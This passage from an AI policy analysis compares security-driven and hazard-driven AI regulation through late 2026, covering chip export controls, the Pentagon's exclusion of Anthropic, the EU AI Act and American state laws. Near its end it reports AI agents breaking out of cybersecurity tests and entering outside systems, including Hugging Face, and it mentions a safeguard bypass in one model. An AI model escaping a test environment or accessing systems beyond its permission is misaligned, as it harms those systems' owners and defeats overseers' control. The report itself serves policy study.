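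The Chinese Communist Party's concern for its own survival has also produced limits on AI. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots able to sway public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and keep the output in line with official values. These rules limit what the public is exposed to, and they protect the state at least as much as users. Chinese officials use the word "security" for both the fear of falling behind and the fear of losing control over speech. The first fear encourages building and the second encourages rules, which supports Deogin's view that the perceived source of a danger matters more than the word.

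### Keeping the chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Training a large AI model takes thousands of these chips running for weeks or months, so a government that controls the chips can slow a rival without inspecting its laboratories. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said a month earlier that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. In this case the talk did come before the policy, since Schmidt's commission had also recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in its 2021 final report.

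Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, responded by making slightly weaker versions for China, and the Commerce Department tightened the thresholds a year later. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful chip that the rules had kept out of China, with the government taking 25 percent of the revenue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the government had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now classes as Chinese military companies. Neither Nvidia nor AMD had delivered any of these chips by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

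A president could still bargain away the restriction on these chips for a share of the sales, despite the argument that they matter to national security.

Chips also reached China without permission. Gregory Allen, a technology analyst who once worked on AI weapons at the Defense Department, estimates in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that billions of dollars' worth got through, some to military research organisations. On 1 December 2026 Huang acknowledged to lawmakers that some chips had been diverted, but said Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, a loophole the Commerce Department addressed with an interim rule in November.

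The export controls may also encourage the development they are meant to slow. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article largely sympathetic to tighter rules, concedes that shutting Nvidia out of China gives its Chinese competitor Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips. Similarly, losing access to American atomic information in 1946 helped push Britain towards building its own bomb. Allen replies that China still finds advanced American chips hard to copy, partly because the United States also restricts the machines used to make them.

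Congress now wants the power to overrule the president on exports of advanced chips. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block licences for advanced chips much as it can block arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking, and the Match Act would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chipmaking tools. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied successfully, with White House support, to keep a milder measure out of that year's defence bill. The difference this time was a scandal in November over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected chip smuggling. Supporters of the bills also cite a Chinese military threat, but that had been part of the argument all along.

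### A reporting rule and two renamed institutes

Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It applied to any company training a model with more than 10^26 calculations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. These companies had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The order gave the government this information but no new power to stop the companies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that such requirements are standard in the drug and aviation industries, so an ordinary law could have imposed them.

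Congress had passed no such law, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later he issued another order that treated Biden's policies as obstacles to American leadership in AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). A defence statute had let Biden impose the rule quickly, but because the rule rested on a presidential order, a later president could end it.

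The national security memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024 survived longer. It told military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most capable models, promised the companies making them help with chips and electricity, and ordered intelligence agencies to protect those companies from foreign espionage. A framework published with it prohibited some uses, such as taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

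Congress has not created that programme. Trump's November 2025 order on the Genesis Mission also compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the mission brings together the Energy Department's laboratories, data and supercomputers for scientific research, and leaves the race to build the strongest general models to private companies.

Britain and the United States have both renamed their AI safety institutes while keeping them open. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security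 as a pretext for regulation, but the centre's new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and testing American ones for cyber and biological risks.

Both institutes kept testing models that companies chose to submit, but they looked for fewer kinds of harm. Neither began building weapons or models. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the American institute early access in August 2024, under its old name, and Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements under the new one, according to Punto Informatico's *Controllo governativo dei nuovi modelli AI negli USA*. The security label seems to have narrowed the institutes' work without changing its basic nature. This is weak evidence of the label's effect, because new governments had taken office in both countries and would probably have changed the institutes' priorities anyway.

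### The Pentagon and a supplier with conditions

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon in a memorandum to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and told officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days. He also wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. The memorandum follows the logic of a race more closely than any other American document on AI, because Hegseth accepted a known danger in order to stay ahead.

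Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a $200 million Pentagon contract and had been the first leading developer to put its models on classified networks. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* reports that Hegseth threatened to cancel the contract and invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company comply. Biden had used the same law to require developers to report their safety tests.

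Anthropic still refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. The order that followed gave the Pentagon 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. PJ Media's conservative commentary *How Much Oversight of AI Does the Government Need* (2026) reports that by early May the Pentagon had agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Microsoft, to use their technology on classified networks for lawful operations.

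The courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge in California set aside a designation under a statute that covers sabotage by "an adversary", because Anthropic had openly and in good faith enforced the terms of its contract. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the company's exclusion under another law, which covers manipulation of a product by "any person". The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that, after a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation overseas, Pentagon officials feared that a defence system that relied on the model might "fail to engage".

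An army could reasonably fear that, and the fear could have justified ending the contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had written the law to stop foreign sabotage, and that the ruling lets the secretary label any contractor who rejects his terms a threat to the nation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, a request the government opposed in November.

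The company, a private supplier, had set two conditions that limited exposure. The government used a national-security power to punish it for them, and the suppliers that replaced it accepted broader terms. The dispute did not slow the development of AI models, including Anthropic's. It shows more clearly than the memorandum how security framing can work against existing limits.

### Who may use the strongest models

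The government took a different approach when an AI model itself looked dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company first gave it only to about 40 organisations, to let them repair their systems. Whoever has such a tool can use it to defend computers or to break into them, which is the choice the National Security Agency faced over the Windows flaw.

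By May officials were discussing a government review of new models before release. This was a sharp change from the year before, when Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would be won "by building", not by worrying about safety. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models without the power to block their release. Tom's Hardware notes that this resembles what the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic.

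On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of models for cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Two days later the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from accessing the company's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has more safeguards and was on general sale. Anthropic could not easily tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

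The government believed someone had found a way around a safeguard in Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that competing models carried the same risk. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the order "baffling" because it cut off allies who were using Mythos to find security flaws in their own systems, even as the administration was relaxing its rules on chips for China.

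On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again. That day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose details it had shared with the authorities. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) quotes a lawyer at a free-speech group who complained that nobody knew how officials chose the approved companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought extensive safety testing was a good idea but didn't like "the government picking the customers". By 1 July the White House had cleared both of Anthropic's models after a cyber review (Ticong, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*, 2026).

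The intervention in these weeks was the strongest any American government had made in AI, and almost all of it concerned the use of models. Nobody ordered Anthropic to stop training models or OpenAI to make a weaker one. The order came closest to limiting production by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's best models, until Lutnick exempted them two weeks later. A longer ban would probably have slowed work on the next model. Repeated release delays might also make developers less willing to pay for training, but less than three weeks was too short to show any such effect.

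Limits on access can still protect people outside the country that imposes them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a rule forcing companies to guard their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so that China cannot copy them. The same precaution would keep the weights from criminals and terrorists. They compare this to the United States ending its biological weapons programme, partly to stop others from copying it. The comparison misses an important difference, because Nixon gave up the American weapons, while the United States keeps its AI models.

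### The accord, the Force and the defence bill

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed what he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The same day Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in most of their documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

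Five days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists the other members as the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The trade commission protects consumers, so hazard framing is represented on the Force. The Force also has to consider how the government learns about AI breaches and other incidents. But Trump described its task as ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high".

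The record of the civilian-led Atomic Energy Commission suggests that the mission matters more than the members' backgrounds. But the Force has no laboratories and cannot license anything, so for now it can only advise. Its report is due after 120 days, at the start of February 2027.

Congress has been more specific about military AI. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would forbid the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft would also require that commanders be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and shut them down, and would create a register of failures and near misses. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also reports that the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and calls for a new command for robots and autonomous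 systems. The Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the office that would have to test the weapons. The committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which one senator had proposed in a separate bill.

These rules would limit how the armed forces use autonomous weapons while encouraging them to acquire more. The 1963 test ban similarly came with a promise of vigorous underground testing. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the bill's final text, so it was unclear how much of the committee's wording had survived.

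The table sorts the measures by what they would do if everybody complied.

| Measure | What it does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, since October 2022 | Deny advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China | Limit on access |
| Reporting rule, 2023 to January 2025 | Made developers report on large models | Closest to a limit on exposure |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Spreads AI through the agencies, guards companies from spies, bans some uses | Building, with limits on access and exposure |
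| Call for a Manhattan-style programme, November 2024 | Would pay for a national effort to reach general AI | Building, not adopted |
| Renamed safety institutes, 2025 | Test models for cyber, biological and similar dangers | Closest to a limit on exposure |
| "AI-first" memorandum, January 2026 | Speeds military use on broad terms | Building |
| Exclusion of Anthropic, March 2026 | Removes a supplier that restricted military uses | Weakens a limit on exposure |
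| Order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Barred foreign nationals from two models | Limit on access, now lifted |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Asks companies to check themselves | Voluntary limit on exposure |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Coordinates policy and reports to the president | None so far |
| Senate draft of the 2027 defence bill | Requires human control and expands autonomous forces | Building, with limits on exposure |

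None of the measures in the table stops an American company from making a more powerful model or slows it down. This is roughly the pattern expected from a national-security framing, which limits rivals' access and encourages builders at home. However, counting the armed forces' adoption of AI as "building" favors the hypothesis, because the Pentagon mostly buys what companies have already made.

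### Who pays for the building?

The government was the Manhattan Project's only customer. Private companies would not have spent $2 billion on an atomic bomb during the war, so the bomb would not have been built without the government. Companies may be building AI for its hundreds of millions of customers rather than for the government.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to *Financial Times* figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The administration's defence request for 2027 included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The four companies' planned spending was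 almost sixteen times the request for AI infrastructure and about two-thirds of the $1.1 trillion the administration requested for defence through the ordinary budget.

The $46 billion was also only a request. It was part of a $350 billion package that Congress had not passed by mid-November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reviewed the budget. By then, voters had given the Democrats control of both chambers starting in January. The Pentagon's $200 million contract with Anthropic was far smaller, and the company gave it up rather than drop its conditions.

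The comparison is rough because the companies' figure covers all their capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses, while the defence figure leaves out secret spending and military AI paid for under other headings. The companies' figure is also for a calendar year, whereas the defence figure is a request for the following fiscal year that the Pentagon might spend over several years. Even if the true defence total were several times larger, commercial investment would still be far ahead. The security label can't explain why most general-purpose AI was built, because companies expected to sell it to offices, programmers and consumers.

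Drones are a better case for the hypothesis. The armed forces are the main buyers of weapons that choose targets with little human help, and funding for these weapons follows arguments about China and other adversaries. As with missiles in the 1950s, a defence ministry decides how many to make and can easily justify more. The Senate's spending bill included $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, which is far less than the administration wanted but still a large programme. People who worry about AI weapons have good reason to expect security framing to produce more of them.

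Security framing may also help AI companies without paying them, by making limits harder to pass. Trump said in 2025 that the AI industry was a baby that needed to grow, and that the government couldn't stop it with "foolish rules". His administration argues that too much regulation would hurt the country in competing with China, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. This argument can help a company more than a contract, since it applies to every rule that might slow a release, including the state and European laws that companies already face.

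It is hard to know how much difference the China argument makes. A government that favours business would probably oppose most AI regulation anyway, and it might cite China because the argument is popular. Nvidia won its H200 sales against the advice of many China hawks in Congress, which suggests that commercial interests can outweigh security ones. But Anthropic lost the use of its two best models for two weeks or more because officials feared that foreigners would misuse them. Although the administration had promised to leave AI companies alone, it intervened when it believed that one of their products could help an enemy attack the United States.

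## What limits has treating AI as a product, health or environmental hazard produced?

Rules that treat AI as a hazard rarely stop a company from making a stronger model, and none of the American security measures has done so either. The European Union and several American states treat AI as a risky product, and nearly all their rules concern what reaches the public. The main exceptions come from local fights over data centres, where residents worried about water, power or noise have blocked buildings that AI companies wanted.

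### Selling AI like a lift or a toy

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. A legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, gives two motives for it. Existing law did not fully cover some harms to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the EU feared that each member state would write its own rules. The second motive helps explain why the Act regulates AI much as the EU regulates toys, lifts and medical devices, by setting requirements that a maker must meet before selling a product anywhere in the Union.

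The duties depend mainly on what a system is for. The Act bans a few uses, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that threaten their rights. "High-risk" systems include software that screens job applicants and AI safety components in medical devices. Their makers must manage risks, keep records, let humans oversee the system and show that it meets the requirements before they sell it. Chatbot makers must disclose that the chatbot is a machine, and makers of most other software have no special duties.

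This scheme fits general-purpose models badly because people can use the same model for almost anything, so the Act sets separate rules for these models. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order.

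Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers limit exposure, while a code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closer to limiting production. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its large-scale risks acceptable. But each company sets its own criteria for that judgment.

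Three weeks before most of its duties for high-risk AI were due to start, the EU postponed them. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties for uses such as hiring now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months late, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028, a year late. Lawmakers said that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready and that compliance was costing more than they had expected. They also narrowed the definition of a safety component and let makers keep selling systems already on the market without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. They cited cost and competitiveness and did not mention a rival power, which suggests that hazard rules can be weakened without a security argument.

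The same regulation also bans companies from selling or using AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or that make child abuse material. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation of the social network X after its Grok tool produced sexual images of real people and possibly of children, and by July the EU had adopted the ban. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that this part of the package moved faster than the rest, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. Although the ban is the strictest new rule in the package, the lawmakers added that it should not stop companies "from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images.

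### What Article 2(3) leaves out

The Act does not cover AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*), whether the organisation using them is public or private. A company that builds software to choose targets for an army therefore has no duties under the Act, while one that builds software to sort job applications will have many. A model sold to both the public and a defence ministry is still covered for its civilian uses.

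According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, the AI Act excludes military and national-security uses because EU treaties leave national security to member states and military AI also falls under public international law. Negotiators added the final wording late in the talks, and lawyers disagree about how far the exclusion reaches. An analysis on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, argues that it conflicts with rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2020, for example, the court held that governments could not escape EU privacy law simply by citing national security when they ordered telephone companies to hand over data. The analysis also argues that national security probably cannot be cleanly separated from public security, which the Act does cover.

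The label changes which law applies, as the hypothesis predicts. The Act requires safety checks on software when it is a product but not when the same software is a weapon. The armed forces won a similar exemption under the ozone rules for fire suppressants they could not replace. But an exclusion removes a legal obstacle but provides no money. European armies will build or buy autonomous weapons according to their budgets and their fear of Russia, and they would probably have ignored or rewritten a civilian law that got in the way.

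The exclusion also weakens the other half of the hypothesis, because the Act provides no evidence on whether hazard framing would restrain a technology that armies want. Lawmakers removed the uses that states care most about before they wrote the limits. People who want limits on military AI have to ask for them in military legislation. In the United States, the Center for American Progress did so in October 2026, when *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for limits in the annual defence bill.

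### Chatbots and safety reports in the American states

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so most American rules that treat AI as a hazard come from the states. Several followed the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, and parents sued the chatbots' makers in 2024 and 2025. New York now requires companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. A California law in force since January 2026 requires similar steps, adds protections for children and lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in August 2025. These laws limit people's exposure to AI products that act as companions or therapists, including those from companies such as OpenAI and Meta, but they don't restrict how powerful the underlying models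 can be.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and what they do to protect children. The orders were part of a study, which imposes no limit and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law, though it can lead to a case. In September 2026 an official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers more broadly.

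A smaller group of laws deals with the most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers of these models must report serious incidents to the state, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model. OpenAI denied the accusation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The legislature's original version would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical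 harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul had that clause removed in negotiations.

California and Illinois turned to audits in 2026. An audit can show whether a company follows its published safety plan, which a publication requirement alone cannot do. But the company still writes the plan, so an auditor may find that it followed a weak one.

Colorado went furthest in regulating ordinary uses and then retreated. Its 2024 law would have required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. The legislature had already postponed it once when xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notifying the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, complained that the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements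 (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The lawsuits probably hurried the change, but Polis had had doubts about the original law since he signed it.

### Residents against data centres

Data centres that train large models can use as much electricity as a city and may need a great deal of water for cooling, so they are where hazard rules come closest to limiting AI development. Neighbours object to noise from fans and generators, higher electricity bills and the strain on wells and rivers, but few of them are trying to slow AI down.

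Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of the power they used, and resumed in 2022 with conditions on efficiency. Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. In August 2025 St Charles, Missouri, passed a one-year ban after residents worried about a project near the wells that supply their drinking water. A pause followed in August 2026 in Texas, which had courted the industry. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 US elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates.

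Local officials can enforce these limits by refusing a permit. The limits rarely bind the developer of a model, though, because the developer can build or rent somewhere else. A pause in one county moves the chips to another, much as the 1963 treaty moved nuclear tests underground. Singapore's example suggests governments tend to lift a pause once builders meet conditions on power use, and an efficient data centre can train a model as well as a wasteful one. The supply of computing power would fall only if many places refused permits at the same time.

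National-security framing can also work against these limits. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to offer federal land for them, including military land. Residents have less say over a project on a military base than over one they can defeat at a county meeting.

The table sorts the main hazard measures as they stood in early December 2026.

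| Measure | Kind of limit | Does it bind frontier developers? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on the most advanced models | Exposure, plus a voluntary promise close to a limit on making | Yes | Requests for information, no fines |
| EU high-risk duties | Exposure | Only for systems with those uses | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| EU ban on sexual images without consent | Exposure | Yes, for systems that lack safeguards | Began on 2 December |
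| Companion chatbot laws | Exposure | When their products act as companions | In force, and Californians can sue |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiries | None so far | They must supply information | Information-gathering |
| California's frontier model law | Exposure, through disclosure | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Exposure, through disclosure | Yes | Starts in January 2027 |
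| Local pauses on data centres | Making, in one place at a time | Indirectly | Officials refuse or delay permits |

### The race with China as an argument against rules

In February 2025 the White House asked for advice on an AI plan, and the largest companies responded. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines their submissions in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", argued that state rules could undermine national security, and offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked Washington to override state laws on the most advanced models so that a single framework could protect national security and let innovation thrive. Amazon wrote that open markets served national security best. Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment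 and warned that an energy shortage could drive developers abroad.

Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that the national-security gain from each extra month of speed outweighs any risk that oversight would reduce. He finds it well beyond the companies. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without "European-style regulations". Democrats also invoked the race but argued that good rules would help the United States win it. Abiri finds a similar pattern in Beijing, where regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance when they wrote their 2023 rules, but kept strict controls on content. He admits that the evidence from China is more circumstantial, because officials there deliberate in private.

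Abiri then argues that sacrificing protections fails even as a security policy, because it depends on three assumptions. The first is that a lead lasts, but the gap in measured performance between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country would be giving up lasting protections for a few months' advantage. The second is that rules slow companies down, but clear rules can reduce uncertainty and draw investment. The third is that the country that gets ahead is safer, but a model released without safeguards may help foreign hackers or someone trying to make a biological weapon. Abiri's comparison with environmental standards, which he credits with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD, is a stretch, since subsidies and cheaper batteries also contributed a lot to those companies' rise.

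His evidence is stronger on what companies and politicians said than on what their words achieved. The submissions also used national security to ask for some oversight, which is awkward for his thesis. Anthropic wanted federal agencies to be able to test any powerful system quickly, and it later supported California's law and opposed a ban on state rules.

Attempts in Congress to override state law are a better test, because they had to win votes. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing the race to China. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump then bypassed Congress with a December 2025 order that set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026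 the Federal Trade Commission, which had been studying the dangers of chatbots, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

The main bill in Congress would instead limit state regulation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The act would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. It would stop states from adding new duties on those developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents, the subjects of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. In November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would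 survive. That month, governors of both parties asked Congress to leave them room to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

Appeals to the race with China have persuaded a president and one chamber of Congress but have not produced a statute. They may still discourage states from acting. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, withdrew a bill on safety plans and incident reports earlier in the year and intends to bring it back. He objects to a three-year federal override of state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

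### Would fifty sets of rules cost the country its lead?

Supporters of a single national rule have a reasonable case. A state that passes a strict law gets the political credit for protecting its residents, while the whole country bears the cost of a slower industry, so states may regulate more than the country as a whole would choose. A developer cannot easily sell one model in California and a different one in Ohio, so the strictest state may set the rule for everybody. And if the lead over China is only a few months, as Abiri's figures suggest, a few months of delay could erase it. Abiri argues that so short a lead is not worth giving up safety for, but someone who thinks that even a brief lead in a dangerous technology could be decisive will see the same figure as a reason to hurry.

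The two-state example gives this argument some support, because a country that is sure its rival will build gains little from slowing down alone. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, made a more practical argument in the panel debate that Keith reports. He said that conflicting rules burden small firms most, and gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but also restrict the information they could use to do it.

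It is unclear how much the existing rules slow companies down. The frontier laws in California and New York apply to a few very rich companies, and publishing a safety plan costs them almost nothing compared with what they spend on chips. In 2026 the government measure that most visibly interrupted an American model was the June order on foreign users, which officials justified on security grounds. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the trade group's main estimate, that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that would be extra tax revenue if businesses adopt AI faster. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and it measures the use of AI across the economy, not a lead over China in the strongest models. Supporters also point to the 1,134 state AI bills introduced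 in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them.

The race with China would be a much stronger argument against a state law that required permission to train a model. No state has such a law, so for now it is mostly an argument against rules on disclosure, discrimination and chatbots.

### Dangers that have not yet hurt anyone

Consumer protection usually begins after someone has been hurt. The chatbot laws followed suicides, and the European ban on sexual images followed the Grok scandal by about six months. In the same regulation, the EU postponed duties meant to prevent harms. Legislators find it easier to act when they can name a victim, which is a serious weakness in dealing with a system that might one day help start an epidemic or escape human control.

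Hazard rules can be precautionary, however. Drug regulators demand trials before a medicine goes on sale, and governments agreed to cut CFCs before anyone had proved that they caused the ozone hole. The AI Act's rules for advanced models list loss of control as a risk, though no such catastrophe has occurred. But product law generally applies only once a product goes on sale, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point.

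Several incidents in 2026 exposed that gap, and none involved a customer using a product as its maker intended. In July OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, and that Google said in September that a Gemini model had done the same to three companies.

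In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the AI Act, argue that the law does not apply to research, testing or development and so leaves Europeans unprotected. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replies in the same article that the EU can enforce it "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the European market. Another official described a narrower power in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they become applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

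The Commission has begun to test its reading. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, asking developers of advanced models about security and outside evaluation. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the hacks, but officials judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month. Its unnamed sources suggested that the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the hacks as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The Commission confirmed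 only that it had sent requests and was studying the replies.

The office that would run these cases employs about 125 people and depends on access to the models. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export-control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. Washington's security restrictions thus delayed a regulator's search for hazards in the same model.

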